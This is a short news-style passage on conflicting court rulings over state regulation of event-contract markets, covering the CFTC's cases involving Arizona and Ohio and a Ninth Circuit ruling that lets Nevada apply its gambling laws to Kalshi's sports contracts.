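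Courts have disagreed about whether states can regulate these markets. The CFTC won a preliminary injunction against Arizona's attempt to do so, but a federal district court in Ohio took a narrower view of the agency's authority, and the CFTC asked an appeals court to overturn that ruling. On 28 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals allowed Nevada to apply its gambling laws to Kalshi's sports contracts.
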